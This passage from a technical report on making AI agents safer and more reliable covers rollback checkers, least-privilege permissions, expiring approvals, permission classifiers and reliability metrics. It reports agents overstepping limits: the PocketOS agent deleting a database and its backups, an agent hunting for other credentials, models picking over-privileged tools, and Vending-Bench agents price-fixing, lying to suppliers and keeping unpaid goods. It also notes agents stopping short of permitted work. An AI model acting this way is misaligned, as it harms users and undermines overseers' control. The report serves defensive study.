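| Both | 36.7 | 76.8 | 79.7 |

The combination came first with all three models, though only slightly with the smallest. It beat the main competing methods in eight of nine comparisons across three benchmarks and three models. In the ninth, on a set of research tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed Reflexion, an older method that retries tasks using written lessons, by 2 points.

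Rolling back to a badly chosen checkpoint can be worse than not rolling back. With Qwen3.8-27B on ScienceWorld, always going back to the beginning gave 71.6% and selecting a checkpoint in a single step gave 72.0%, both below the 75.6% that the agent achieved with lessons and no rollback.

A lesson can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues report cases where an incorrect diagnosis sent the agent back to an approach that didn't work, and warn that an overly broad lesson can rule out a good approach. Lessons therefore need dates and conditions, like other memories, for example "the partner's service timed out at 12:03".

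In the flight example, the harness also has to separate facts that a rollback changes from facts that it doesn't. Suppose the agent reserves seat 14C, writes a draft itinerary and then rolls back. The rollback deletes the draft, so "the itinerary is finished" is no longer true. But the harness must keep the fact "seat 14C is reserved for this customer", because the reservation remains in the airline's system. The simulated household has no facts of this second kind, because a rollback returns everything in it to the earlier state. For real services, the harness has to get them from the log of external effects.

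The harness should also keep its counters outside the checkpoint. If a rollback restores an earlier count of failed repairs, the agent can fail and roll back indefinitely without reaching the limit of two.

### Proving that a restore, fork or merge is safe

Some harnesses can also fork a run into several branches and later merge them. The travel agent might examine the morning flight in one branch and the evening flight in another. Both branches inherit the customer's approval to spend 100 euros, so without a shared record each could buy a ticket.

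Zheng, Song and colleagues (August 2026) show how to decide whether such an operation is safe. In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and merges that branch into the current run. A harness that has only the restored files might ask the school for approval again, or continue with L even though the payment to R has already been authorised.

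Their checker works from a record that the agent can't edit:

1. It lists every order of tool calls that would finish the task within the rules, given what has already happened.
2. It removes any order that would, at some point along the way, leave a required option with no permitted way to finish.
3. It repeats this until nothing more needs removing, because each removal can affect other orders.
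4. If any orders remain, the harness permits exactly those. If none remain, it refuses the operation.

Repeating the removal matters when two plans are safe separately but not together. Suppose a software team must keep two options open. A normal release requires approval and then deployment, and an emergency release requires deployment and then a report. The rules forbid approval after deployment. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer finish a normal release, so the checker removes the emergency order. That leaves no way to finish an emergency release, so the checker removes the normal order too. With no order left, the harness refuses to combine the plans.

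Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a restore, fork or merge exactly when a safe way to carry it out exists. It therefore never accepts an unsafe operation and never refuses a safe one, as defined by the rules and requirements it receives. They also prove that the checker needs four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and its required results
- which calls refer to the same action
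- what the harness has already authorised and how far each call has got
- which version of the rules applies to a call made while the operation takes effect

If any one of these is missing, two situations that need opposite answers can look identical. A tool call that goes through between the check and the operation can also make the verdict outdated, so the harness has to discard it and check again. If the verdict still holds, the harness switches to the new rules in one indivisible step, much like a conditional write.

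The proof depends on assumptions that many companies can't yet meet. Every tool call must pass through the trusted harness, and outside services must accept idempotency keys or answer queries about past requests. Someone also has to write the rules and required results in a form the checker can use. Zheng, Song and colleagues verified the core of the proof with the proof-checking program Lean and tested the checker on small cases, but report no trials with agents doing real work. Checking took at most about 50 milliseconds in those cases, including one where six calls could run in any order, giving 720 possible orders. Ten such calls have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a company would need to fix the order of most steps in advance.

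## Limiting what the agent may do, and for how long

Rollbacks and refunds repair harm only after it has happened, so a harness also needs limits that block a harmful call before it runs. These limits can also go out of date, because a permission that suited one task or one price may be wrong a few minutes later.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS. The agent was working on a task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials, the keys and passwords that give it access to services. It used an access token, a credential that grants certain rights to whoever sends it. The token had wider rights than intended, and the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call.

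In a case like this, the founder knows what task the agent had and what the company expected the token to permit, while the hosting provider knows which rights the token carried and whether copies of the data survived where the customer couldn't see them. A customer's report that the backups are gone therefore doesn't prove that the data is permanently lost. At Replit, the rollback worked after the agent had said it was impossible. But even a full recovery would not explain why one call could do so much damage.

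A different limit could have stopped the damage at each step:

| Step | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent works on a test task | Credentials and network access that reach only the test environment |
| It meets a credential problem | A rule that it must stop and ask for access instead of using another credential |
| It uses a token with wide rights | A token that covers one kind of operation in one environment and expires with the task |
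| It requests the deletion | A check that asks a person before deleting anything outside the test environment |
| The service removes the database and the backups | Backups that the agent's credentials can't delete, or a delay before a deletion becomes final |

The limit in the second row addresses behavior also seen in other agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that met a login error and searched for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Anthropic now blocks such searches because those credentials may belong to a different task.

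### Least privilege at five levels

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task needs. Agents often have far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token would let the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access.

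A harness can limit access at five levels:

| Level | Flight example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Tools for fares, seats, this booking, payment and messages, but none for issuing vouchers |
| Whether a call is allowed now | Payment only while the customer's approval is valid |
| Which arguments a call may contain | This booking, the card on file, and at most 100 euros |
| What data comes back | The last four digits of the card, and no other passengers' details |
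| What a sub-agent inherits | Fare searches only, for a sub-agent that compares flights |

Hiding a tool is the simplest limit, but it can leave the agent unable to finish its task. In ComplexMCP, hiding tools that looked irrelevant halved one model's success rate. A payment tool, for example, can stay visible throughout the run if the harness checks each call to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding on permission at every tool call instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start.

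Limits on returned data matter because whatever the agent reads stays in its context. If the harness later withdraws access to a customer's file, the agent still has the file's contents. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose recording that a session has handled private data and applying stricter rules until someone discards the session's context.

Sub-agents need their own limits because a request can look more official as it passes from one agent to the next. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task appears to come from the user. Anthropic checks the instruction before it reaches the sub-agent, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's own choice. Sub-agents should also share one spending limit, like the branches of a forked run.

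The right limits depend on the task, so a developer can't set them all in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's needs become clear only when the user states a task, and they change with the next task. For example, an agent has to write in one comment box to comment on an issue, but it only has to read to summarize the same issue.

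### Allow, ask or deny

To apply these limits, the harness has to separate the model's request from the decision to carry it out. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software built this way, in which the model proposes an action and the surrounding program authorises it. For a proposed call c, the decision can follow a simple rule:

- **Deny** if a prohibition matches c, or if no rule covers it.
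- **Ask** if a rule covers c but requires an approval that is missing or no longer valid.
- **Allow** in all other cases.

Checking prohibitions before permissions prevents a general permission from overriding a specific prohibition. The enforcement system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses this order, and it blocks any call that no rule mentions. Its rules can restrict the arguments an agent passes to a tool as well as the tools it may call. For example, one rule lets an agent send chat messages only to the user who gave it the task.

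For the flight change, the rules turn the task contract's list of allowed actions into checks that a program can run:

| Proposed call | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fare, a seat map or a booking | It concerns this customer's flight change | Allow |
| Reserve a seat | The agent has no seat reserved on the new flight | Allow |
| Change the booking or charge the card | The approval is valid, covers the current total, and no earlier call has done the same thing | Allow |
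| Change the booking or charge the card | The price is above the approved limit, or the approval has expired | Ask the customer |
| Message this customer | The message doesn't claim success before the end-state check has passed | Allow |
| Charge a second time, change another customer's booking or delete a record | None | Deny |
| Anything else | None | Deny |

Ordinary code can enforce most of these conditions. The condition on messages is harder to enforce, because a program can't reliably tell whether a sentence claims success. The harness could use a fixed template for the confirmation and send it only after the check.

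A refusal should include a reason, so that the agent can look for a permitted way to continue. Shi and colleagues give the agent an explanation and a reminder of the user's task. Anthropic also tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, its harness stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

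### Approvals that expire

An approval records what someone wanted when they gave it, based on what they knew. It becomes stale when they change their mind, when the facts behind it change, or when the task ends.

An approval can also cover less than it seems to. Anthropic uses a second model, called a classifier, to decide whether Claude Code may carry out an action. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user's permission covered it. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared version history.

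The harness can avoid this problem by storing each approval as a record with precise contents:

| Part | Value at noon |
|---|---|
| Person | This customer, in her message of 12:00 |
| Action and arguments | Move this booking from 13 May to the 09:20 flight on 14 May, and charge the card on file once |
| Limit | At most 100 euros in total, including taxes |
| State | Version 17 of the booking |
| End | 12:15, or earlier if she withdraws or the agent completes the change |

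An approval A then permits a call c at time t only if

match(A, c) ∧ v = v_A ∧ t < t_A ∧ ¬withdrawn ∧ ¬used

match(A, c) means the call's arguments fit the approval, v is the booking's current version, v_A is the version in the approval and t_A is the expiry time. The last two conditions mean the customer hasn't withdrawn the approval and the agent hasn't used it for the same step. All five conditions must hold when the harness sends the call; it isn't enough that they held when the model proposed it.

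Suppose the fare rises from 80 to 95 euros at 12:03. The total is still within the limit, so the harness pays. If the fare rises to 130 euros, the call no longer matches the approval, and the harness writes to the customer: "The change now costs 130 euros instead of 80. Nothing has been charged. Do you still want it?" If she agrees, the harness cancels the old approval and stores a new one with the new limit, the current booking version and a new expiry time. If the old approval stayed valid, the agent would hold two and could use both.

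Her answer can also be out of date, so the harness should give every question an expiry time and check the fare again after she answers.

An approval for exactly 80 euros would be stricter, but the harness would have to ask her again if the fare rose by one cent, and the fare could rise again while she was reading the message. An upper limit lets her decide once how much she is willing to pay. Similarly, the harness can carry the approval over to version 18 of the booking if the change is harmless, but it should ask her if the departure time has changed.

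The expiry time mainly protects against changes that the harness can't look up. The harness reads the fare again before paying anyway, but it can't find out that the customer has changed her mind if she hasn't told anyone yet.

### Access that expires

Credentials need expiry times for the same reason. A token created for one job can remain valid long after everyone has forgotten what it was for. In the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent permanently holds a small set of permissions and borrows others when it needs them. The longest loan of a permission x is

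ℓ_max(x) = L / w(x)

where w(x) is the permission's power and L is a constant. In their example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, and L is 60 minutes. The agent can then borrow permission to read for 60 minutes, to write for 20 and to administer for a little under 7. When a loan ends, the permission disappears without any action by the agent.

Borrowing also draws on a budget that refills over time. The price rises as the session approaches a combination that the company has forbidden, such as reading untrusted text, handling private data and being able to send data out. If φ is the share of that combination the session would have, the price is multiplied by

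1 / (1 − φ)

This is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system never grants the third, even if the agent has already given back one of the others.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must repair a failing software build. It first borrows permission to read the code, then borrows write access, and returns both after six minutes of writing. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The figures come from a simulation that only illustrates the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would take such prices into account.

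Even when permission expires, withdrawing access takes time, because services may keep copies of a token and requests already on their way still go through. A short time limit also does little against an action that takes only one call, like the PocketOS deletion. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend a complete ban or a separate approval for each use.

### How well enforcement works

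Limits sometimes have to change during a run, because the agent discovers what a task involves only as it works. Progent lets a language model write the first set of rules from the user's request and propose changes later. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. If they add even one permitted call, someone has to approve them. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, makes the comparison. A model that has misunderstood the task can still propose a dangerous permission, but it can't put one into effect by itself.

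In the flight example, the first rules might allow the agent to change any one of the customer's bookings. Once the agent has found the right booking, new rules can restrict it to that one, and this needs no approval. If the airline's website is down, letting the agent use the partner's service instead would add a permission, so Progent requires approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that place harmful instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, chat and office work, the share of these instructions that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first set of rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and in the main tests Shi and colleagues approved all such requests automatically to imitate a careless user. GPT-4o, now an old model, both ran the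 agent and wrote the rules.

Rules can also block work that the user wants done. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved the agents' success on ordinary tasks. This is only indirect evidence about wrongly refused calls, because an agent may still finish a task another way after a call is refused.

Anthropic directly counted the actions that Claude Code's classifier wrongly refused. The classifier runs a quick filter on every action, then a slower review with reasoning on any action the filter flags.

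| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column covers 10,000 calls made by Anthropic's employees. The second covers only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, so the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The slower review removed nearly all the wrong refusals but let through more than twice as many harmful actions.

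Even at a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block at least one harmless action in about 55% of runs with 200 calls, if errors are independent. Each mistake usually adds one extra attempt, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and continues.

A classifier can judge actions that no rule covers, but it sometimes gets them wrong. Progent applies its rules exactly, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that the rules themselves may be wrong. The paper adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop harmful text in an answer. Since May 2026, Progent has relied on a language model to write the rules for each task, which saves work, but the rules can still be wrong. If the model writes a spending limit of 1,000 euros instead of 100, Progent will let the agent spend up to 1,000.

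### Why agents choose more power than they need

Even with good limits, an agent can choose a needlessly powerful tool when several permitted tools can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, and 6 of the models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios.

Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, which have more authority or bypass a safeguard. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools use the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary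 ones.

The figure of 6 in 11 therefore mostly measures how models react to failure. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool before any failure in only 5 scenarios, after one failure in another 13, and after two failures in another 35. An agent may respond to a temporary error by using more authority when it only needs to try again.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test in October with eight models, using different settings and a different tool order. Some rates were very different. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. DeepSeek-v3.2's fell from 31.8% to 18.6%. Both models had been among the original six, so the count of 6 in 11 depends on how the test is run.

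The original measure can also make models look more cautious than they are. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios.

Parkinson and colleagues then tried two remedies. They gave the models a written instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. They also labelled each tool with its kind of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool at any point.

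| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In a task to publish an article, Qwen3.5 without labels switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first call, which worked.

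An agent can also avoid powerful tools by giving up. Without either remedy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 20% of the scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe, but it leaves the user to finish the job. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

Even with both remedies, Qwen3.5 used a powerful tool it didn't need in 39% of scenarios. If the harness had blocked those tools, the figure would have been zero, whatever the model chose. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training or instructing a model never to do something only makes that action less likely, by an amount that depends on the situation, while a program that checks every call gives the same answer each time.

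In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing a long-horizon model, one that works on long tasks, after it had acted against its instructions.

General safety training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. The harm score of one, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 41.9% to 6.7% on a standard test, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, though another model, Qwen3-8B, still made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%.

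Instructions are still useful for choices that the limits leave open. A rule can allow both a tool that edits one record and a tool that edits many, because some tasks need the bulk tool. It takes judgement to see that the current task needs only the single-record tool. Instructions can also cover situations nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

The harness can enforce limits reliably only if every call passes through it. If a tool keeps its own credentials, the harness may limit what the agent asks the tool to do but not what the tool can do. A company should therefore set the same limits in the service itself, for example with a payment account that refuses charges above 100 euros. The harness should also keep the rules and the approval records where the agent can't edit them.

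### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than it seems, because people who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

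The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had missed. Using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), so human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases in the earlier post.

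Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

Frequent permission prompts can reduce protection because users switch them off. According to the August post, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled, and nearly half of active command-line users had created rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

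### When to ask a person

The case for autonomy is that a person who approves nearly everything adds delay and little safety. An agent that waits two hours for approval also acts on older information. Anthropic reports that business customers who used the classifier produced about 25% more proposed code changes, though this may be because the most active users adopted it first.

The case for approval is that a person should make some decisions, however accurate the classifier is. For example, only the customer knows whether moving her flight is worth 130 euros to her. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is also a poor safeguard for a production database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

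People seem to pay more attention when a question concerns something they care about. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Plans are also more likely to need discussion, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that people read some requests.

It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask questions rarely, and to ask about results. Claude Code lets the agent work without review when it reads files or edits files inside the project, where version control can restore them. A classifier reviews most other actions. A travel company could likewise let its agent search fares, block it from issuing refunds or changing other customers' bookings, and have it ask only about decisions involving money and travel dates.

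If the agent asked the customer to approve a fare search, a seat map and a booking query, she would be in the habit of pressing "yes" by the time it asked about payment. One message can cover everything she has to decide: the new date and time, the maximum price, the card to charge and when her approval expires. The agent then needs to contact her again only if one of these changes or her approval expires before the airline has moved her flight.

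## Measuring reliability before and after release

Contracts, checks and permission limits reduce errors, but a company still has to measure how often the whole agent fails. The usual measure is the average success rate on test tasks, but two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how often they fail on a repeated request, how well they handle changes and how much harm their failures do.

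### Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose three agents each complete 90% of the tasks in a test, and then attempt every task eight times.

| Agent | Succeeds in one attempt | Succeeds in all eight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.48 |
| Always completes half the tasks, and has an 80% chance on the others | 90% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Always completes nine tasks in ten, and never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1 |

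The first result is 0.9⁸ and the second is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2. The third agent is the easiest to manage because the company can find the tasks that always fail and give them to staff.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, call the figure in the third column pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

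C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 20%. For one task this is very rough, but the average over many tasks is accurate. The ratio in the last column comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test in Southeast Asian languages, which divides pass^k by the success rate for one attempt.

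A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not payments, because a company can't charge a card several times and keep the best result.

In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, the second figure would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

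The database comparison can miss broken rules. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm can still pass, because the database ends up correct.

### What a series of clean runs proves

If an agent fails with probability p and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series is the one that would produce such a series 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

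p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it changes 10,000 flights a month, that still allows up to 100 failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The rule counts only detected failures. If the company's checks detect a share d of all failures, the limit becomes 3/(nd). If they detect half, 300 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 2%.

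The runs also have to resemble real use. Repeating one flight-change request 300 times gives good evidence about that request but almost none about a booking with two passengers. For the same reason, tests with few tasks have a wide margin of error. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists a 40% pass rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 30 tasks, with a likely range of 24% to 56%.

### Stricter standards mean shorter tasks

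A company can also get more reliability from an agent by giving it shorter tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the link between task length and reliability with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

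Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, would be about two and a half minutes if the pattern continues for very short tasks, which a company would have to test.

A time horizon is still an average over tasks. An 80% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that the model has an 80% chance of completing each task, or that it always completes four-fifths of them and always fails the rest. Only running each task several times can distinguish these cases.

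### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties that engineers already use for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants.

| Property | What it covers | Main measure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, through similar steps and at similar cost | For results, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task |
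| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently | Success rate under the change divided by the ordinary rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence c matches the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure | 1 minus the average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times their average severity |

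They average the first three into an overall score and report safety separately. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of runs would score 0.99 for safety, and averaging this with the other scores would make the disasters even harder to notice.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The experimenters also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of tool calls and data, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

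Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over two years of model releases, it improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some were much more sensitive than others to a reworded request. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the main risk in the flight example.

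Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA this didn't help much in telling successes from failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every run and succeeds 90% of the time is accurate on average, but its reports don't show staff which runs to check.

The definitions may explain part of the slow progress. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and one that improves from a 10% to a 50% chance of success on every task becomes more useful while its consistency score for results falls from 0.64 to 0. The scores for tool failures and changed formats had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum. At high accuracy, consistency has to improve too, because an average success rate of 98% guarantees a score of at least 0.92. These points weaken the comparison of the two trends, but the models still failed to repeat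 many of their successes.

The results also come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in their consistency calculation after the first version of the paper, so the later figures replace the earlier ones.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work with statistical tests that compare the agent's steps before and after a change. It reports that agents that handled reworded instructions well were brittle when the task's structure changed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents cope well with changed environments, but the changes they tested were to names and formats. Raj and colleagues went further in some tests, for example by moving the description of a software fault into an issue tracker that the agent had to query. A good robustness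 score therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested.

### Combining repetition, rewording and faults

An agent may handle a reworded request or a tool failure separately but not both at once. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore measures reliability as a function of three quantities:

R(k, ε, λ)

Here k is the number of attempts that must all succeed, ε is how heavily the test alters the request, and λ is how often it injects faults. Light alterations replace words with synonyms or change the date format. Stronger ones add irrelevant details or have the user correct the request midway. The faults include timeouts, limits on the number of calls, incomplete replies, changed data formats and stale data.

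Each altered request should lead to the same end state as the original. "Move my flight to 14 May" and "I need to leave a day later, on the 14th" should both leave the customer on the same flight with one charge. A developer can therefore write many versions of a request and check every result with the same program.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the more heavily altered ones, and GPT-4o had a similar drop. On the travel tasks, without injected faults, an agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls succeeded 87.5% of the time in a single attempt and 75% of the time in both of two attempts. It failed some travel tasks because it left out the payment information needed to confirm a booking.

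The differences between faults are less certain. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts (98.75%) and 75 of 80 with call limits (93.75%), a gap of only four runs. Gupta used 20 tasks, two models that are now old, and only two attempts per task. The claim that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20 to 40% doesn't follow from the published tables. Gupta also didn't test stale data or changed formats separately, so the results don't show how much either one reduces reliability on its own.

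### Tests in which the clock keeps running

A test that pauses while the model thinks gives slow agents an advantage they won't have in use. *Gaia2* (Froger et al.) measures this with tasks that have deadlines. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues by message who will order a cab, and order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The table shows GPT-5's success rates at three levels of reasoning.

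| Reasoning | Tasks with many actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at long sequences of actions but worse at meeting deadlines. When the experimenters stopped the simulated clock while the model reasoned, GPT-5's score on the deadline tasks at high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A company that tests its agent with the clock stopped could therefore choose the wrong reasoning setting for time-sensitive work.

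Slow reasoning explains only part of the low scores, since even with the clock stopped, both models failed about two-thirds or more of the tasks. Some tasks also required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the harness couldn't carry out. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and faster ones may do better.

Disturbances lowered scores too. GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 48% over the five basic groups of tasks. It scored 35% on a sample of those tasks when tool failures, changed call formats and irrelevant messages were added.

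The best model can also depend on the conditions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five models in a grid game where hazards spread, rules are hidden and the agent's own actions become less reliable partway through. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on the smallest and largest grids, at 50% and 38%, while Gemini 3 Flash led on the middle one with 42%. With only 50 games per grid, chance may explain some of these changes in ranking, but they are still a reason to test candidate models on the company's own tasks instead of choosing one from a leaderboard.

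### Running a business for a simulated year

Short tests can miss errors that build up over thousands of steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a simulated vending machine business. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops, and they rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context filled up, so a larger context alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

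Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the environment less dependable. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to earn as much as it can, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, so agents no longer inevitably deteriorate over long runs.

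A company would learn more about an agent's reliability from its success rate, measured as the share of runs that ended above a set balance and broke no rules, than from its average final balance. An average of five or six runs can hide a bad one.

Newer models don't always score higher in this test. Andon Labs' post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The $1,947 difference could be chance, because the margin of error on Opus 5's average is about $2,100.

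The change in conduct is harder to dismiss. In all six games where several agents competed, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about 30 times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't paid for. A company that compared only the balances would have treated GPT-6 Sol as a clear improvement.

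### How tests go stale

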